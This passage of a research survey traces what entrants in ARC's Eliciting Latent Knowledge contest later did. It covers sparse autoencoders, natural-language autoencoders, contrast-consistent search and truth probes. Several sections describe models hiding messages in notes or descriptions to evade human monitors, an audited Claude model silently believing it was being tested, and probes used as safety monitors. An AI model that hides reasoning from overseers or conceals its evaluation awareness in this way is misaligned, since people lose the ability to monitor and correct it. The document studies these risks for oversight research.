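The paper's Kevin Wang, who worked at Redwood Research, may not be the contest winner of that name. ML Anthology's entry for *Wang, Kevin Ro* lists only this paper. Neither source connects the researcher to ARC's contest, so the census leaves the winner unclassified. Bryan Chen is also hard to identify. The reference list of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) names a "B. Chen" as a coauthor of an Anthropic interpretability paper, but a surname and an initial aren't enough to identify the winner.

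Schiefer co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), which set out the hypothesis that Cunningham and colleagues later tested in their September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Jermyn and Curtis Huebner, another winner, for feedback on that paper. Jermyn and Schiefer also co-wrote Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, which used a similar method. Cunningham then co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model.

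Jermyn made the clearest change of career. According to his Simons Foundation staff profile, *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, he had a doctorate in astronomy and worked on stars and turbulence at the Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022. He then became an independent researcher on AI interpretability, safety and existential risk. He worked with Evan Hubinger, Johannes Treutlein and others on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which covers the risks of predictive AI systems and strategies for using them. Given the timing, the contest may have helped him change fields, but he may have entered because he had already decided to.

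Schiefer's case is even less clear. The contest closed in February 2022, and a substantial Anthropic paper he co-authored came out seven months later. The research for it, and perhaps his interest in the subject, could easily have begun before the contest.

Jermyn, Cunningham and Marks, who had won prizes in ARC's contest with separate entries, all helped write a March 2025 study of hidden objectives in language models. Jermyn described it as a collaboration between Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams.

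This does not make sparse autoencoders a product of the contest, since Cunningham and colleagues built on earlier work by Lee Sharkey and others at Conjecture. Jermyn and Schiefer's entry compressed the predictor's state to discard whatever a reporter would need to imitate a viewer, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to keep all the information and make it readable. Other researchers have since developed the method further. Varma contributed to a 2024 version with separate "gates", which *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites.

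Some researchers prefer simpler tools for monitoring AI systems. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders are unreliable for this purpose and instead uses probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. It credits later work by Cunningham and colleagues with showing how little extra compute a monitor needs when it reuses activations the main model has already computed.

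*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) shows how little compute a probe needs. A probe that reads all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment. The model itself uses about 54 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, which is over 140,000 times as many. In tests on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, probes were about as hard to get around as a language model trained for the same task. These tests are easier than ELK in one important way, because people can usually recognize a dangerous request and label it correctly.

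### Retreats, reviews and a recruit who wasn't a winner

ARC tried to keep its winners involved after paying them. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a grant to ARC for a research and networking event for the winners. (It gives the amount as $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another.) The plan was for participants to run most of the event, telling each other about their work, and for visiting professional researchers to present theirs.

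Bergal, who evaluated the grant, considered the case for it straightforward. The winners were presumably unusually likely to be able to contribute to AI alignment, and Bergal thought retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved. The report does not cover what the winners did afterwards.

The fund also gave $316,000 in June 2022 to SERI MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. Cunningham later took part in MATS and, with colleagues, listed it as an affiliation on their 2023 paper. A winner looking for a way into the field in 2022 therefore had several sources of help, which makes the effect of the prize hard to isolate.

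The contest also influenced people who won little or nothing. The entrant who had objected to ARC's worst-case standard later wrote a review of what ELK had done for them and for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. The entrant recalled that in January and February 2022, people discussed training strategies over lunch and dinner and held weekend retreats about ELK. Many junior researchers used the contest to find out whether they were suited to theoretical alignment research. The reviewer most valued seeing ARC's method of proposing and breaking strategies in action.

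They guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly 500. The lower figure looks safe because, at the first round's rate of 25 people for every 30 proposals, the 197 proposals would have come from about 164 people. Others surely read the report or went to a retreat without entering. The upper figure is harder to check and depends on what counts as engaging.

Tamera Lanham is the reviewer's best example of someone whose career the contest changed. The reviewer, who knew her from an effective altruism group at the University of Pennsylvania, asked her to come to Berkeley so they could work on ELK together. She came, got to know people in AI safety, and later moved there to build her technical skills. By the time of the review, she was a research resident at Anthropic, working on externalized reasoning oversight, which aims to make models reason in text that people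 can check.

The reviewer thought the contest had sped up Lanham's move considerably but wasn't sure whether or when she would otherwise have come. In 2023 Lanham was the first author of *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which examined whether models rely on the reasoning they write down. The paper is also one of six on Nicholas Schiefer's Hugging Face profile, which lists Anthropic as his organization. Being invited to work on the contest may have helped Lanham's career as much as a prize helped a winner's, an effect that a count of winners would not include.

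The review also mentions some drawbacks. With so many discussing the same problem, people may have thought less independently about alignment. Many readers were confused about how ELK fitted into a larger plan, and asked whether it was the whole alignment problem, or how anyone would safely get such a capable predictor. The reviewer reported that people commonly found the ELK report long and dense.

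Another reviewer was more positive and considered the ELK report among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth and development of the AI safety community, partly because it focused a lot of attention on one problem at once. They believed ELK remained unsolved but saw no need to ask for follow-up work because there was already plenty.

Both reviewers were still active on forums where people discuss AI safety, so their reviews provide little evidence about entrants who lost interest and stopped reading those forums. Lanham's story is the only one of its kind in the first review, and the reviewer admitted not knowing how many similar cases there were. The story shows that the contest could bring someone into the field, but not how often it did.

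### "Not even wrong"

Some entrants who won nothing carried on the discussion. After learning that they hadn't won, one shared their idea in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, in case it was useful to someone else. The idea was to deliberately train a human simulator, then penalize the reporter for using a similar amount of computation.

Another entrant had no experience in AI safety but knew how to exploit weaknesses in complex technical systems, and wanted to see how they would do if they thought about alignment for 100 hours. They submitted a proposal in January 2022. ARC commented briefly on the entrant's account of working on the problem but not on their analysis, and didn't reply when the entrant wrote back to ask about the analysis. The entrant eventually published the proposal on LessWrong and asked whether it was "Not Even Wrong", meaning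 too confused to be worth correcting.

Their analysis reduced the SmartVault to three yes-or-no values:

- The observable is "yes" if the camera shows a diamond.
- The secret is "yes" if the diamond is a fake.
- The answer is what the AI tells the owner.

The answer should be "yes" only when the observable is "yes" and the secret is "no". But the people who write the training labels can't see the secret. The entrant concluded that nobody can solve the problem without assuming something about how the AI works. They suggested, for example, corrupting some of the AI's computations during training to force it to develop a particular structure.

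One reader replied that this analysis left out the part of ELK that offers some hope. In the original problem, a reporter can learn from simple events that people understand and might apply the lesson to complicated ones. The entrant's version has only three yes-or-no values, so the reporter has nothing simpler to learn from. The entrant answered that they had simplified the problem to show that progress requires explicitly relaxing some of ARC's assumptions. The reader's criticism of the analysis is reasonable, but the entrant's conclusion is close to an objection that another reader made after ARC published its results.

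Someone else compared the contest to applying for jobs, where a person who reaches the last round of interviews twice and gets neither job shouldn't conclude that they were a terrible candidate. ARC had handled hundreds of submissions, so its silence was at most weak evidence about any one of them. The entrant found this helpful and thanked the people who had criticized the proposal in detail.

They also asked how AI safety could attract people from other professions, such as military officers, hardware manufacturers and security specialists, if researchers would find most of these people's first attempts hopelessly confused. ARC had wanted the contest to help newcomers start contributing, but this newcomer had read the whole report and spent a long time on it without learning from ARC what was wrong with their reasoning. ARC had two researchers and 197 proposals, so it could hardly have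 explained every failure in detail.

The entrant said they were happy to have taken part and had no complaint against ARC, but that the answers might affect their interest in contributing to AI safety. They chose to stay pseudonymous, so their post can't be matched to any later work.

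## Did anyone keep developing a strategy they had submitted?

Several entrants published their strategies and defended them for a few weeks or months, but no entrant is confirmed to have later tested one in an experiment or written a paper about it. The latest dated step is a post by Hoagy Cunningham from 30 April 2022, about ten weeks after the contest closed.

The most popular idea in the contest returned in 2026 as a working method. Researchers now train a model to describe another model's activations in English, and they score each description by how well a third model can rebuild the activations from it. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind this method, won a prize in the contest for a different strategy.

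### What entrants published

| Entrant | Strategy | Last confirmed step | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar | Make forecasts depend on the reporter's answers | Public write-up and a reply to a reader | None |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Make the model take notes in human terms | Second post, 30 April 2022 | None |
| Calvin McCarter | Keep the reporter from modeling human thought | Summary under the contest results | None |
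| Scott Viteri | Match the machine's predictions to a person's | Revised contest entry | Planned |
| John Maxwell | Forecast readings from sensors that don't exist | Comments answering ARC | None |
| Abram Demski | Change the predictor's state and check the reporter's answers | Someone else's post about the strategy | None |
| "P" | Find the answer that best explains the activations | A reply to ARC, later withdrawn | None |

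Krakovna, Varma and Kumar divided the system into two parts. One part watches the first half of a video and answers questions about it. The other has to forecast the second half, and can learn what is happening in the video only by asking those questions. Honest answers should therefore lead to better forecasts whenever a good forecast requires more understanding than a person has.

They saw that this could fail if the reporter hid information in its answers, or if the forecaster asked a question like "what was the input?" and did all the work itself. They suggested penalizing answers that were long, unpredictable or unlike human speech. A reader who knew a little about emergent communication, the study of how agents that learn together develop their own signals, doubted that hidden messages had a simple remedy. The reply was that the penalty should discourage arbitrary variations in wording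 but would not solve the general problem.

Cunningham also accepted that hidden messages were the biggest flaw in the note-taking strategy, and tried to fix it in *ELK Sub—Note-taking in internal rollouts*. While the model reasons, it must periodically turn its internal state into notes and continue from them. Before it continues, a "Synonymizer" rewords the notes without changing their meaning, which destroys any code that depends on the wording. The model could still hide a code in the content, for instance by making up irrelevant events. Cunningham suggested training several models separately and having each continue from another's notes. They would all understand the ordinary meaning of the notes, but not each other's codes. Cunningham expected the models to develop a common code eventually, but hoped that swapping notes would at least limit how much they could hide.

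Cunningham wanted to give the model a few "free bits", signals with no fixed meaning, for anything it could not put into words. Researchers could then focus on interpreting those signals instead of the whole network. This is the closest link between the entry and Cunningham's later research on sparse autoencoders, but a sparse autoencoder works on a model's existing activations and needs no notes.

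McCarter's "mind-blindness" strategy earned an honorable mention. One model learns to imitate human answers. A detector tries to predict that model's activations from the reporter's, and training penalizes the reporter whenever the detector succeeds. The detector uses activations because a dishonest reporter's answers could easily hide its information about people. McCarter had not fully checked the strategy against ARC's counterexamples and asked readers to help. ARC's argument about scrambled reporters applies to it, since a scrambled human simulator could also go undetected.

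Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, proposed learning a translation F from the machine's state of knowledge to a person's. A good translation should make these two results agree:

F(Predict_M(s, o_M)) ≈ Predict_H(F(s), o_H)

Here, s is the machine's current state, and o_M and o_H are what the machine and the person observe next. On the left, the machine updates its knowledge and F translates the result. On the right, F translates first, and the person's way of predicting then updates the translation. Training reduces the distance between the two results, with an extra penalty for differences that matter to the person's goals.

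Viteri noticed that this condition may not identify a single translation. If the only states are "diamond" and "no diamond", a translation that swaps them can do as well as the correct one. If both the machine and the person predict by adding 1 to a number, the translation F can add any fixed amount without causing a mismatch. Viteri assumed that real states of knowledge have enough connections to rule out such ties.

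The document also proposes an experiment in a grid world such as the Game of Life. Two networks would learn to predict the grid from blurred views of it, such as the highest value in each two-by-two block. The "machine" network would train longer than the "human" one, and Viteri would measure how much of the machine's state could still be recovered after translation. The document contains no results.

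Maxwell's case for imaginary sensors went further into the details of training data. ARC had objected that a predictor might give strange forecasts for a sensor it knows does not exist. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's list of counterexamples, a long defense that is evidently Maxwell's describes how to train against this:

1. Film the vault with no microphone in it.
2. Install a microphone, film the vault again and record the sound.
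3. Train the model to forecast that sound from the first film, where the microphone is missing.

A model that predicted that a missing microphone would record silence would do badly. The comments extend the idea to sensors that nobody can build. For a "telepathic" sensor, someone would enter the vault, think for a moment and open box Y. The training data would then include the reading "The person intends to open box Y" from just before the person moved.

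Christiano replied that the model could learn to predict whatever process people had used to make up the readings. This is the original problem again, with invented sensor readings in place of human answers. He thought it would make a real difference if the model had learned nothing about some kinds of sensor, but doubted that this was feasible, since a model can hardly learn a lot about human civilization without learning that people can build microphones.

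Demski's strategy has the clearest follow-up by someone else. A participant in the SERI MATS mentoring program wrote a post about the strategy, with Evan Hubinger and Leo Gao as mentors. Commenters discussed changing the predictor's inputs instead of its internal state. One saw no new objection in principle, but thought this might require larger changes and so make the honest reporter harder to single out.

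### P's withdrawn reply

P, who anonymously won $10,000 for a proposal to compress the predictor's state, was the entrant who told ARC that it had misclassified a different proposal. That proposal was to learn how likely different activations are for each possible answer, then choose the most probable answer given the predictor's actual activations.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and P went through several rounds of comments on ARC's results before establishing what P had in mind. ARC first imagined a fast program that outputs one set of activations. Such a program could work out the scene a person would expect from the answer and fill in the remaining activations at random. P pointed out that the model was supposed to learn how probable different activations are, so filling them in at random would give it a terrible score.

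ARC then considered a model that generates the activations one after another, and thought such a model would do best mainly by copying the predictor. P called this kind of model probably the worst possible choice and recommended a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates all the activations at once from the question, the answer and some random numbers. ARC had in fact been looking at a different one of P's submissions.

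P expected the model to answer honestly because the answers in the training data are correct, so a model that allowed for people's mistakes would do extra computation without getting a better score. P thought even a partial failure would be tolerable, because if the model linked "yes" to both the diamond and its image on camera, an AI seeking a "yes" would keep both in place.

ARC noted that a single answer contains very little information about the activations. A yes-or-no answer can shorten the model's description of them by at most one bit on average, and there may be thousands of activations. The model might describe the activations almost as well without using the answer.

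Some made-up numbers illustrate ARC's tentative counterexample. Suppose the activations represent a theft behind faked footage. An honest model might assign the theft a probability 900 times as high if the answer is "no" as if it is "yes". This outweighs the footage, which shows a diamond and is, say, 100 times as likely if the answer is "yes". But a model that generates the signs of tampering first may infer that the person who answered was fooled. It then assigns the theft the same probability for either answer, so only the footage affects the result, which is "yes".

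P replied that the model had no reason to learn this distrust, because the people who answer are always right in the training data. The reply now has a note that P no longer endorses it. The exchange ends there, with ARC's counterexample still informal. Another reader suggested using P's method to train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors.

Other winners had doubts about their own ideas too. One, whose proposal had won $10,000, posted it late and wasn't sure the method was promising in practice, although they hadn't found a very convincing counterexample. Holden Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education and, after his first 10 to 15 hours, didn't expect to produce a winning entry. His later ideas were good enough for a prize, but he didn't see them as substantive progress on alignment. If other winners felt the same way, that may help explain why they worked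 on something else next.

### Turning activations into text

The most common contest entry rewarded a reporter if a second AI could guess the predictor's activations from its answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built something very similar at Anthropic. Their method uses two language models. The activation verbalizer receives a set of activations, h, from the model under study and writes a short description, z. The activation reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate of the activations, AR(z). Training reduces the average value of

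‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activations, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

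When both models started as plain copies of the model under study, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained the pair on Claude's summaries of the text that had produced each set of activations. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the contest's terms, the verbalizer is the reporter and the reconstructor is the second AI. But the verbalizer writes free-form descriptions instead of answering questions, and it never trains on human judgments about what is true. It first learns to summarize text that anyone could read, much as a human simulator would. Only the reconstruction reward trains it to add what the model has inferred.

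The descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

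They also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's behavior. The model was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

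In another test, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents using other methods, and they could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained pair also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model with little loss in score, so auditors may not need to train a new pair for every version.

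Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this indirectly by comparing situations in which it should be more or less suspicious. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the inputs to be more realistic.

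However, the descriptions often contain false details. When a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false details usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring words.

### Do the descriptions contain hidden messages?

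Descriptions can get a good reconstruction score without making sense to people. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on the initial training with summaries and a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier way of writing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the danger as descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but a human reader can't understand.

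Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out this danger. If the verbalizer swaps "safe" and "stolen" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back, the score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions learns the opposite of the truth. Viteri's example of swapping "diamond" and "no diamond" had the same structure.

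Denamganaï tested for private codes by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. Cunningham's proposal that models swap notes was similar, but the swapping was part of training, not a test. The outside reconstructor did no worse than the original partner with the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, but the original partner did better in some tests with the verbalizer for Gemma-3-12B, which suggests that this pair had developed a private convention.

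Private codes did not explain the main weakness, though. For each of about 90 conversations per model, Denamganaï prepared a true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A language model then ranked the accounts using either the description or the full conversation. On a scale where 0% is its score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the descriptions, and 92% to 100% with the full conversations. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation the activations came from.

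Another of Denamganaï's tests is closer to ELK, because reading the conversation was not enough to determine the answer. Denamganaï ran the model with and without a hint in the prompt to find out whether the hint had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. A probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, which is an omission rather than a coded message. The omission may be due to the problem ARC raised with P, that a single yes-or-no fact makes very little difference to the overall score.

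The verbalizer can also earn a good score by repeating the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions in a document. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive word fragments on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the document's last 12 fragments instead of a description scored 0.64, while the full method scored about 0.8. Copying could therefore earn much of the reward without telling a reader anything new about the document. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar had raised much the same worry when they imagined a forecaster that just asks for the input. The 2026 researchers did not think copying was a major problem yet, because the 12-position version did about as well as the standard one on most other tests and better on one.

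### Did the method come from the contest?

There is no evidence that it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' review of related work mentions neither ELK nor the contest. It covers sparse autoencoders, models trained to answer questions about activations, and HyperSteer, a system that turns written prompts into changes to a model's activations. Denamganaï analyzes the method using signaling games, a much older idea from the philosopher David Lewis in which a speaker and a listener settle on what their signals mean.

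Marks, the last author on the Anthropic paper, is the only person who connects it to the contest. But his contest entry was about making the reporter continuous, which has little to do with reconstruction. He may well have remembered the other entries from the published results, but his involvement in both doesn't establish that the idea came from the contest.

Independent discovery is also quite plausible. The researcher Chalnev arrived at a closely related method at about the same time as the Anthropic team, without working with them. In the 2022 contest, the most common version of the most popular winning strategy was to reward a reporter for helping another model guess the activations. Since many entrants thought of this within a few weeks, others could easily have thought of it four years later.

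## Which entrants went on to study what language models know?

Five of the contest's winners later ran experiments on what language models know: Sam Marks, Oam Patel, Vikrant Varma, Stefan Schouten and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. Marks's papers cover truth directions and lie detection. Patel, Varma and Schouten each used or criticized a method that was not a contest entry and was published in December 2022, ten months after the contest closed.

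### Looking for knowledge without labels

The method is contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read a model's knowledge from its activations without anyone labeling the answers. They relied on a simple fact about truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS looks for a direction in the activations on which the two get opposite truth values:

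1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes", and do the same for "No". Otherwise a probe could succeed just by detecting the last word.
4. Train a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" statement is true and p⁻ that the "No" statement is.

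For each pair, training tries to minimize

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, though they also described a way to decide without labels.

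They tried CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe with access to the correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS was still 83.8% accurate on that model.

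This was promising for ELK because it separated a model's output from the information in its activations. But people knew the answers to all the test questions, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on facts that no person could check.

### Patel: pushing a model toward the truth

Oam Patel and Kenneth Li, working at Harvard, asked whether moving activations along such a direction would make a model more truthful. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about things people often get wrong. The researchers first trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using answers labeled true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of the answers correctly. They reported a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and how often the model itself answered correctly.

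To close the gap, they picked the heads with the most accurate probes and changed each one's activations as the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is how much its activations vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. In the best version, θ pointed from the average activations for false answers to the average for true ones. In one set of tests, the researchers chose 48 heads and α = 15.

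A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" every time. The main score therefore multiplies truthfulness by informativeness:

| Model | Main score before | Main score after | Truthful before | Truthful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 88.6% |

Dividing the main score by the truthfulness score shows the cost. Vicuna's informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%, while Alpaca's barely changed.

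When Li and colleagues allowed each method only 5% of the questions, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's main score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting example answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%. The same directions also raised scores on three other tests, all of general knowledge, by between 1.5 and 5 percentage points.

Labels made a large difference. The direction between the labeled averages gave a main score of 42.3%, while the direction from CCS, which uses no labels, gave 33.4%, hardly better than the 31.2% for a random direction. TruthfulQA distinguishes the truth from popular mistakes, so a probe that tracked common opinion would do badly on it, but a probe that tracked the beliefs of a well-informed person would do well despite also being a human simulator.

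### Varma: a probe that finds Alice's opinion

Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that CCS doesn't look for knowledge at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, began with a short proof. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, h, which equals 1 or 0. It could be whether someone has added the word "banana" to the question. Now let the probe output

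p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The banana probe therefore has the same CCS loss as a perfect truth probe. A second proof shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the formula, for any probe there are others that give arbitrary answers and have the same loss.

The proofs don't show that training will find such a probe, and a simple probe can only use features that are easy to read from the activations. So the researchers tested whether training would find one, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to a random half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The probes were supposed to detect whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the reviews with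 "Banana" from those with "Shed".

Nobody would expect real data to look like that, so the next test replaced the random words with a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, stated at random that Alice thought it was positive or negative, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Two quite different probes would satisfy CCS:

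| Review | Alice's stated opinion | Probe for the review | Probe for Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | "Positive" | "Positive" |
| Positive | Negative | "Positive" | "Negative" |
| Negative | Positive | "Negative" | "Positive" |
| Negative | Negative | "Negative" | "Negative" |

When Alice calls a glowing review negative, a probe for the review's actual sentiment gives "I think it is positive" a probability near 1 and "I think it is negative" a probability near 0. A probe for Alice's opinion gives the reverse. Both probes are confident and consistent, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. In practice, CCS found the probe for Alice's opinion. The activations fell into two main groups according to what Alice thought, and the difference between good and bad reviews showed up only within those groups.

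Like ARC's human simulator, the probe for Alice's opinion reports what somebody believes and does as well in training as the honest alternative. But the human simulator goes undetected because the training data leave out the cases it would get wrong. Alice disagrees with the review about half the time, and the data include all those disagreements, but CCS can't use them because it has no labels showing who is right. When Farquhar and colleagues gave a probe the correct labels, it worked well in all their experiments, but such labels aren't available in the SmartVault.

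The researchers also raised a less interesting explanation themselves. The probe may just be checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs. A further experiment made this shortcut harder to use. Alice answered some example questions about the topic of a text, and she was always correct unless the topic was a company. She got those wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. On a new text about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Their behavior is closer to the human simulator's, since the prompt didn't state Alice's answer for the new text. Two other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the correct topic.

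The researchers also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which has no consistency condition. This suggests that the condition has little effect and that both methods pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations.

Burns had argued that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that all of those beliefs would pass a consistency test. They expected more elaborate consistency conditions to have the same problem, though they tested only existing methods.

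Other researchers have tried to fix CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes how the activations are normalized, because their most prominent feature may not be knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still tests CCS, among other methods.

### Schouten: truth directions depend on context

Stefan Schouten, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, studied what happens to these directions when other sentences come before the one being judged. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses school science questions, among other data. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Before the answer, the prompt can state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. These premises should raise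 the probability a probe assigns to "December" and lower the probability it assigns to "June", while a string of random characters should change neither.

The premises shifted the probabilities as expected. One probe on Llama2-7B, trained on answers without premises, gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after premises that supported them, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. But random characters moved the probability about as far as the real premises did, and unrelated sentences moved it 90% as far. Training with premises reduced both effects to a bit over half that of the real premises, which is still large for text that has no bearing on the answer.

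Schouten and colleagues then changed the activations instead of the text. In Llama2-13B, they moved a premise's activations toward "false" along the probe's direction, and the conclusions that followed from the premise became less probable by up to about ten percentage points. So the model seems to use this direction when it reasons from one sentence to the next.

They also compared two versions of another model, OLMo-7B. In the later layers, the version trained to follow instructions was more likely to treat the text's claims as true, even when they conflicted with the model's own evaluation. A reporter that reads such a direction could therefore describe what the prompt claims instead of what the model would otherwise treat as true.

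The paper introduced a variant of CCS that trains more reliably. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks CCS again and acknowledges funding from the same Huawei project, so the Amsterdam group may well have kept developing the method.

### Krasheninnikov: trusted sources and timestamps

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov studied what leads a language model to treat a claim as true. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), he and his colleagues gave 4,000 famous people random aliases and trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, in two stages.

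In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a meaningless tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. Definitions with one tag always agreed with other training text, such as a question about what xyz did and the answer "Queen", while definitions with a second tag never did. In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags.

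The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to treat one source as more reliable and applied this to new claims, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The effect grew with the size of the model and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. Oddly, when the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, definitions with a tag the model had never seen helped even more than those with the reliable tag.

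Krasheninnikov and colleagues also looked for this trust in the model's activations. Training had changed what the model treated as true, but when the tag, alias and name appeared in the usual order, a linear probe could not identify which tag had introduced an alias.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) later found that the order in which they had trained a model on facts could be read from its activations. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people, one after another. When they averaged the activations for each set and projected them onto a plane, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training. A probe could tell whether a person appeared in the first set or the last with over 90% accuracy, including for people it had not been trained on.

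The researchers checked what this timestamp measures:

- Training on an old set again moved it to the "most recent" end of the line, so the direction doesn't record when the model first saw something.
- After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but this was still above chance.
- Differences in the size of the activations or the model's confidence explained only a small part of the result.

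In a version with two sets, the model could learn to identify which one an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy. This could matter because a model that can tell which beliefs are recent might single out those that developers had inserted through extra training. So far, nobody has observed this. The experiments used small models, and nobody has shown that a model uses the timestamp unless it has been trained to do so.

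### What did these papers owe to the contest?

Very little, judging by what they cite and how their methods work.

| Winner | Strategy in the contest | Later paper | Cites the ELK report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oam Patel | Train a sequence of reporters | Li and colleagues | No |
| Vikrant Varma | Make forecasts depend on the reporter's answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Yes |
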